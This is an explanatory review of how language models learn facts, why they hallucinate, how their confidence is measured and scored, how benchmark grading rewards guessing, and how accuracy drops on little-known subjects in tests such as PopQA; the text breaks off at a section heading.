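# Hallucination, popularity bias and miscalibration in post-trained language models, and correction with external knowledge

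## How language models learn facts and how their confidence is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now use them to look things up. Some of the answers are false but read just like the true ones. Researchers use the term hallucination for a plausible statement by a model that is false or that the source it was given does not support. Two other faults make hallucinations harder to catch. Models do worst on subjects that few people write about, which is one form of popularity bias. They are also often miscalibrated, meaning that the confidence that goes with an answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Many remedies bring in knowledge from outside the model. Retrieval, for instance, finds passages in a store of documents and adds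 them to the model's input.

### Pretraining

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

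Language models learn facts as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. For example, a model predicts the word after "The capital of France is" better if it gives "Paris" a high probability. Facts stored in the weights this way are usually called parametric knowledge.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, watched this happen under controlled conditions. They invented a population of people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and trained small models on short biographies of them. For the test they used sentence patterns that the model had never seen for that person, so repeating a memorised sentence was no help. Learning went through three phases:

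- The model picked up general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common.
- Progress then stopped, at the level that an ideal model with no knowledge of any individual would reach. The more people in the population, the longer this plateau lasted, almost in proportion.
- Finally the model began to link particular names to particular facts.

During the plateau, the model was forming the internal circuits that connect an attribute to a name. When the researchers gave an untrained model a trained model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words influence a prediction, the plateau disappeared.

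In an experiment with models of about 44 million parameters trained on artificial text, the models began giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data as soon as they could recall facts about people who were. They were less confident about the unfamiliar people, so their confidence carried some information about whom they had seen in training. Further training on new people quickly damaged what the models had learned about the old ones, well before they learned much about the new ones, which is one reason to keep new knowledge in an external store. The experiment shows a mechanism, but it can't be used to estimate how often commercial models err, because the models were small and the text was artificial.

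Real text also covers the world very unevenly, with a few people and places appearing on millions of pages and most on only a handful. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact occurs in the pretraining text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. The relationship appears early in training and grows stronger.

### Post-training

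A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Post-training is the whole process of turning a base model into a model like Tülu 3, and it takes three main forms.

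In **supervised fine-tuning**, developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses by predicting them token by token, as in pretraining. This teaches the model the format of question and answer, and it is most of what people mean by instruction tuning.

**Human preferences.** People compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). In both methods, the training signal applies to the whole response and reflects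 what people preferred. Lambert calls a learned reward a proxy at best, and it can be a poor proxy for truth.

**Outcome rewards.** Where a rule can check the result, as in mathematics with a known answer or code with a set of tests, developers can drop the reward model and reward correct final answers. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero this way. For each question the model made 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer, plus one for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The training procedure compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

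advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts end in the right number and all 16 have the right format. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But the formula doesn't include the quality of the argument, so an attempt that reaches the right number through a faulty step gets the same advantage as a sound one.

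Olmo 3 went through imitation, preference training and outcome rewards, in that order. Its reasoning version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, is much better at mathematics than the earlier OLMo 2 Instruct 32B but worse at recalling obscure facts. It scores 96.2 against the earlier model's 49.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 30.9 against 37.2 on PopQA, a test that leans towards little-known subjects. The two models also differ in pretraining data, so the drop on PopQA cannot be attributed to post-training alone.

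### False statements, unfaithful statements and popular ones

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which are false claims regardless of the input, and faithfulness errors, which are statements inconsistent with the supplied source, even if they are true. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, which a model summarizes as saying the regulator rejected it. An unfaithful answer can also be factually correct. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document claiming that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model that is supposed to answer from this document but gives Paris as the location is factually correct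 but unfaithful to its source.

Bang and colleagues prefer a narrower definition, in which an output is a hallucination only if it conflicts with the input or the training data. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 would then be out of date, but not hallucinating, if it named Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This distinction helps developers look for the cause of an error, but a user who asks after the 2024 Paris Games still gets a wrong answer, which counts as a hallucination under the broader definition at the start of this section. The difference between factuality and faithfulness matters more for remedies, because adding a document to the input supplies facts that the weights lack, but the model may contradict the document.

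Popularity bias has two senses. The milder is that models recall facts about well-known subjects more accurately than facts about obscure ones. The other is that a model gives a famous wrong answer instead of a less famous right one. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied this second sense with multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. In one question, the correct answer was Marie de' Medici, but the open model DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked Marguerite of Valois, whose popularity score, based on Wikipedia page views, is much higher.

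Their main result, that models choose popular wrong answers 66% of the time, is weaker evidence of popularity bias than it looks, because every wrong option in that setting is more popular than the right one, so an error made for any reason adds to the count. Accuracy is a better measure. Llama-3-8B's accuracy barely changed when famous wrong options replaced random ones (44.9% to 45.5%), perhaps because a very famous name is sometimes easy to rule out. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and reached 67.3% when all the wrong options were less famous than the right one. Famous wrong options therefore seem to lower accuracy by several percentage points, at least in some models.

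Errors do more harm when a language model acts on its answers than when it only shows them to a reader. A language agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly plans, calls tools such as a search engine or a booking service, observes the results and writes notes to a memory. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors in such a system can spread from step to step and accumulate. For example, an agent that gets the date of a conference wrong might book a hotel for that date, save the date in its notes, and a week later treat the note as an established fact.

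### Three ways to read confidence

An agent or a person could prevent many of these errors by checking the doubtful answers. This requires a numerical estimate of how doubtful each answer is, which researchers obtain in three main ways.

Answer-token probability measures confidence using probabilities that the model already computes. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the confidence in an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, its confidence is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.68. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so some researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. The confidence in the same answer therefore differs by 20 percentage points depending on which measure the researcher chooses.

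Another method, usually called P(True), uses the model's own judgment of its answer. The researcher gives the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found these probabilities well calibrated when the prompt contained a few worked examples, and less so without them. They also found that models have more difficulty judging their own answers than other statements, since models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible.

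The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a version in which researchers show the model the question and its full response, ask for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain), and divide the score by 100. This works with any model that can write a number. It is also the only one of the three methods whose result an ordinary user can see.

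According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), some studies favour stated percentages as the measure of a model's confidence and others favour token probabilities. The result can change with how the comparison is run, even for identical answers. A claim that a model is "well calibrated" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of confidence the researchers measured.

### Scoring confidence

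A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Post-training often weakens this agreement. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

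ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. If a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 70 are right, they all fall in one bin and the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20.

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

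Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the example, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong answer contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. Lower scores are better.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, which makes its ECE zero. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

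AUROC has the opposite weakness. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so raising all of them by the same amount leaves it unchanged. If a model gives its 70 right answers 93% confidence and its 30 wrong answers 83%, its AUROC is perfect because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, even though all the answers given 83% confidence are wrong.

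| Confidence on 100 answers, 70 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 93% on right answers, 83% on wrong ones | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

The model with the perfect ranking has the worst ECE in the table, 0.30. Its Brier score, which measures both calibration and ranking, equals that of the model whose confidence never varies. The ECE also depends on bin width. The value of 0.30 comes from bins ten points wide, which separate 83% and 93%. With bins twenty points wide, both values fall into the same bin and the ECE drops to 0.20, although no answer has changed.

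Which failure matters more depends on how the confidence scores are used. An engineer with a few hundred questions whose answers are known could find a cut-off between 83% and 93% and send everything below it for checking. A good ranking is enough for that. Someone who reads "83% sure" on a screen needs answers with that score to be right about 83% of the time. Neither can expect much help from the developers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

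## The birthday question: why training and grading reward confident guesses

A model could avoid many errors by abstaining (declining to answer) when its confidence is low, but in practice models often answer anyway. In a small test reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai, the paper's first author, was born in autumn.

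*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version published in *Nature*, opens instead with the acronym PGGB, which stands for Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT expanded it as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude as the name of an investment fund and DeepSeek as "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

A few hand-picked examples can't show how common such errors are. The two papers offer an explanation for the errors, consisting of a theorem about pretraining and an argument about how developers grade finished models.

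### Why generating is harder than checking

The theorem compares writing statements with labelling them. Imagine a pile of statements about birthdays. Half come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are random falsehoods. The task is to label each statement as valid or as an error, and Kalai and colleagues call it the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement: label a statement valid if its probability is above some cut-off, and an error otherwise. The theorem shows that a model that labels badly must also write falsehoods, unless it departs from the training text in a particular way:

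err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **V** and **E** are the valid statements and the plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are their numbers.
- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the pile that the model labels wrongly. The cut-off is 1/|E|, which is the probability each false statement would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the false ones.
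- **δ** is the gap between two totals, both taken over the statements that the model places above the cut-off. One total is the probability that the model gives to those statements. The other is the share of real text that they make up.

To prove this, suppose a false statement lies above the cut-off, so the model labels it valid. The statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. That is at least twice its share of the pile, which gives the factor of 2.

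Now suppose that many true statements lie below the cut-off, so the model labels them errors. If δ is small, the model places about as much probability below the cut-off as real text does. The true statements there can take up very little of that probability, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| altogether, so the rest must go to false statements.

A single birthday makes a workable example. There are 364 wrong dates, one right date and the reply "I don't know", which counts as valid. Real text always gives the right date. The bound then works out as follows for four imaginary models:

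| What the model does | err_iiv | δ | Bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates | 0.50 | 0 | at least 0.99 | 0.997 |
| Always gives the right date | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Always replies "I don't know" | 0.50 | 1 | none | 0 |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 0.50 | 1 | none | 1 |

The evenly spread model is like a base model whose training data never included this birthday, and the bound is almost equal to its true error rate. When δ is 1, the bound is negative, so it excludes no error rate. One of the models with δ = 1 never errs and the other always does, so a large δ allows a model to be honest but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

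### Facts that appear once

A model can work out the spelling of a word it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out a person's birthday from their name. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound, using a method Alan Turing devised to estimate how much a sample has missed.

Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species recorded only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is 20/100, or 20%. Many one-off sightings indicate that many species remain unseen.

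The same reasoning works for birthdays. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text concern people whose birthday appears exactly once, then about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthday never appeared. A base model that names a date for these unseen people is right about once in 365 times, so we should expect it to err on at least about 20% of birthday facts. We count the people whose birthday appears once only to estimate how many others are missing, and the model may recall the birthdays it saw once perfectly.

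In full, the bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate (the 20%), N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. It holds with a probability of at least 99% for any training algorithm whatever, so a larger or cleverer model can't escape it. It does require a great deal of data. With N = 100 million and δ = 0, the floor is about 18%. With N = 10,000 the third term alone is 0.90 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can get within a fraction of a percentage point of the singleton rate when N is large, so 20% is close to the best that a model with δ = 0 can do.

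The result agrees with what Zucchet and colleagues saw in small models, which were confidently wrong about people missing from their training data. Kalai and colleagues also say that a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

The singleton rate doesn't explain every error. It is near zero for countries' capitals, because almost every capital appears many times in the training text, and models rarely get capitals wrong. The titles of books and papers also appear repeatedly, on publishers' sites and in lists of references, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores these titles less reliably than a database would. Letter counting is a clearer example of an error with another cause. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1,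 which spelled the word out letter by letter before answering, correctly counted one. V3's training text wasn't missing a fact, but models receive words as tokens of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward.

### How δ ties a well-fitted model to errors

Both bounds subtract δ, so they matter only if δ is small, which there is good reason to expect after pretraining. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to the statements above the cut-off, but these make up only 60% of real text, so δ is 0.10. Scaling all their probabilities down slightly, and the others up so that the total is still 1, makes the model predict real text better. Pretraining favours such changes because it minimises the average of −log(probability) over the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of this average, as one begins to rescale, equals δ in size, so a small rescaling improves the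 model whenever δ is not zero. Training that has settled should therefore leave δ close to zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

A well-fitted base model guesses at birthdays it doesn't know because biographies usually give a date. If it often wrote "birthday unknown" instead, it would match the text less well, and training would push it back towards dates. Adding text in which writers admit they don't know something doesn't solve the problem either, because what a writer doesn't know is a poor guide to what the model has failed to learn.

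This kind of calibration is much weaker than the kind expected calibration error measures. δ depends on a single cut-off, and it compares the model's output with real text rather than its confidence with its accuracy. A model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero, even though it couldn't distinguish true statements from false ones. Conversely, a post-trained model whose output contains far more abstentions than ordinary text has a large δ, but its confidence in the answers it does give may still match their accuracy.

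### Why a system that can abstain need not hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to Xu and colleagues (2024) and others. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. The theorem permits this because the system abstains far more often than ordinary text does, so its δ is large. Only base models, which pretraining keeps close to the text, have to err. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered.

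The counterexample shows that a system without hallucinations is possible, but not how useful one can be, since the database answers almost nothing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), both cited in the preprint, prove that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. In practice, a developer must decide how many right answers to give up to avoid a wrong one, and the usual tests set that tradeoff badly.

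### One point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 50% chance of being right therefore earns 0.5 points on average, and a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point. Any guess that could be right does better on average than abstaining.

The conventional remedy is a penalty for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the examiner chooses. For a model whose answer has probability c of being right, the average score from answering is

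c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 50% sure can expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence it can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used similar penalties.

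Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which another model rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions still suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, while "I don't know" might get only a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful.

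Accuracy alone can put two models in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

The o4-mini model has higher accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. A developer who chose between them by accuracy alone would pick the model that guesses.

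"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination survives post-training because benchmarks reward confident guesses. Developers use benchmark scores to compare data, methods and candidate models, so released models tend to behave in the ways benchmarks reward. This is plausible, but the paper's evidence concerns how tests are marked and how finished models score. It does not compare models trained under different marking schemes, so the size of the effect remains unknown. Three of its four authors also work or have worked at OpenAI, one of the companies whose training choices are at issue, and blaming shared benchmarks spreads responsibility across many developers.

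### Stating the marking scheme in the question

If a question doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, the model has no basis for choosing how cautious to be, since no single level of caution suits every penalty. The preprint therefore proposed telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. It also recommended putting these instructions into the benchmarks that developers already follow, rather than building another hallucination test.

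The *Nature* version generalises this idea to "open rubric" questions, which make clear how errors and abstentions will be scored. The rubric may give credit for abstaining instead of penalising errors, to the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should still answer only when its confidence is above 75%. The rubric may also impose no penalty and ask for a best guess. When the instructions made clear that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower than o4-mini's because it abstained more often, not because it had less knowledge.

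The *Nature* version also includes an experiment that the preprint lacked. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations on four leading models. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then checks whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table gives average scores without and with the method.

| | No penalty, rubric unstated | No penalty, rubric stated | Penalty of 1, rubric unstated | Penalty of 1, rubric stated |
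|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy marking, the method lowers every model's score, so a developer who follows the leaderboard has a reason to reject it. With a stated rubric, it raises every score, even when wrong answers carry no penalty. The no-penalty comparison somewhat overstates the case for the proposal. When the rubric included an instruction never to abstain, the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt to choose the better of the two answers. Those accuracy gains therefore come from a different method, which might have raised ordinary accuracy too.

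The models respond differently when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 and no special method, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the prompt left out the penalty and 0.22 when the prompt described it. But the models still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores even when the prompt included the rubric, and would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question.

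### Objections to the assumptions

The theorem assumes clean training text made of questions like those users will later ask, along with their answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. They expect the error rate to be higher where the assumption fails, but they don't prove it. The singleton bound also assumes that each fact is random, independent of all others and equally likely to take any value. Birthdays fit this well, but birthplaces don't, because a surname often hints at a country, and a model that picks up the hint can guess much better than chance. The 20% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for every kind of obscure fact. Applying it to a real model would also require counting how often each fact occurs in that model's training text.

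According to the preprint, the grading argument still applies to models with a search engine. They have less need to guess, but searches sometimes fail, and when they do, grading by accuracy still rewards a guess. Search also doesn't help with errors such as miscounted letters.

Dividing answers into right, wrong and abstained is also crude. A biography with one wrong date and an entirely invented one both count as errors, and a hedged reply such as "probably in autumn" doesn't fit neatly into any category. The paper acknowledges this but argues that three categories are at least better than two.

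A harder problem is that people rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that conventional tests, which don't state a threshold either, are closer to ordinary use in this respect. Even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly needs a default for when none is given, and the right default for a pub quiz is wrong for a question about the load limit of a lift. Open rubrics can test whether a model adjusts its caution when told to, but someone still has to choose that default.

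### Accuracy and hallucination rates in current models

Some leaderboards now penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score runs from −100 to 100 and is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even leading models scored only slightly above zero. By September 2026 the best score on the company's *AA-Omniscience* page was 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

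The company then removed questions that had become too easy. The early November 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page show how far accuracy and restraint can diverge. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if an error cost 3 points |
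|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | about 22% | about 70% | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 | about 45 |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of 70% means that when the model lacks the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining. About a quarter of its answers are false, not 70%. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model answers well, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. On the original version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate, at 1%. On the newer version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%.

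Claude Fable 5.1's extra nine points of accuracy may be worth having if a user can easily check the answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon is a much better choice when errors have serious consequences. Gemini 4 Carbon's results also show that a leading model can combine high accuracy with frequent abstention, which supports the claim that confident guessing is avoidable. They don't show whether new marking schemes caused this.

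These scores also count towards the company's overall ranking of models, its Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. This weighting can discourage guessing even though accuracy counts for twice as much. For a model that gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, one more right answer in place of an abstention adds about 0.036 points to its index score, while one more wrong answer subtracts 0.125. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the guess has at least a 78% chance of being right. For a weaker model with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 declined, the threshold is about 48%. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions that makes up another 10% of the index, still rewards guessing because it gives credit only for right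 answers.

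## PopQA: why models fail on little-known people and places

Most facts appear in the training text less often than the capital of France but more often than the birthdays in the singleton bound, which appear only once. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, to find out how accuracy changes over this range. Their paper, *When Not to Trust Language Models*, points out that older question sets dealt mostly with well-known subjects, so they revealed little about less familiar ones.

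### Building questions from a knowledge graph

The questions come from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relationship and an object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Mallen and colleagues sampled triples from 16 kinds of relationship, including occupations, film directors and capitals, and wrote a question template for each kind. The birthplace template, for example, gives "In what city was Dante born?" An answer counts as right if it contains any object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relationship.

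PopQA measures a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, a proxy for how often people write about it online. Counting mentions in the training text would be more direct, but it takes a lot of computing, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text. Page views also have the advantage that a system can look them up before the model answers.

Mallen and colleagues tested ten models that could not look anything up. The best, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the open model GPT-Neo 20B answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, size made little difference. GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Most of the benefit of size came from subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month.

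Popularity mattered less for some relationships than for others. Models did well at naming a place's country even when the place was obscure, because place names often hint at the country. They could also get some colour questions right by answering "red". A film's title gives little clue to its director, and popularity made a much bigger difference on questions like that. PopQA scores therefore reflect some guessing as well as memory.

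These models are long out of date, but researchers still use PopQA, for example to evaluate the Olmo 3 models.

### Counting documents in the training text

Page views show what people read about, which may differ from what a model saw in training. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted training documents instead. For the question about Dante's birthplace, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. Tagging the names in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. The counts are rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

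Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the trivia questions in the TriviaQA dataset that had around 10 relevant documents in its training text, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

There is evidence that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered a similar set of questions when they could read the relevant Wikipedia text, and people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest training documents. However, finding an answer on a page is a different task from remembering it.

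The researchers then tested causation by changing the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had had only a few, because the original model could rarely answer them.

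The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain some of the drop. Training a third model with the same amount of text deleted at random would have shown how much. But the drop was largest where the deletions removed the most evidence, and shorter training alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

Collecting more web text may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that they largely agreed on which facts had many documents and which had few (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose only linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that trend suggested that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM model tested. This extrapolation shows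 how slowly accuracy improved with size in 2022, but it reaches too far beyond the data to be a useful forecast.

### Popularity in recent models

The accuracy gap between well-known and little-known subjects has persisted in much stronger models. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) describes a test in which models write longer passages about rivers, natural disasters and cars. GPT-5's factual accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.88 for popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 for obscure ones, depending on the topic.

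The pattern is less regular when researchers measure how many facts a model produces separately from the share of its statements that are correct. *Beyond Questions* (2026) groups subjects by the number of recorded statements about them. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the recorded facts about the least documented subjects and 47% about the best documented, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as subjects became better documented. Llama 4 Scout produced only about 9% of the facts, regardless of how well documented the subject was.

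Some questions have several right answers, and PopQA gives full credit for any one of them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests whether models give every right answer to such questions about little-known facts. The best model, Kimi-K3, did so 52% of the time, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 at 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the full set for 38% of the facts, part of it for 56% and nothing correct for 6%. A model can therefore score well under PopQA's rules while leaving out much of the answer.

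### Is the fact missing, or can the model not recall it?

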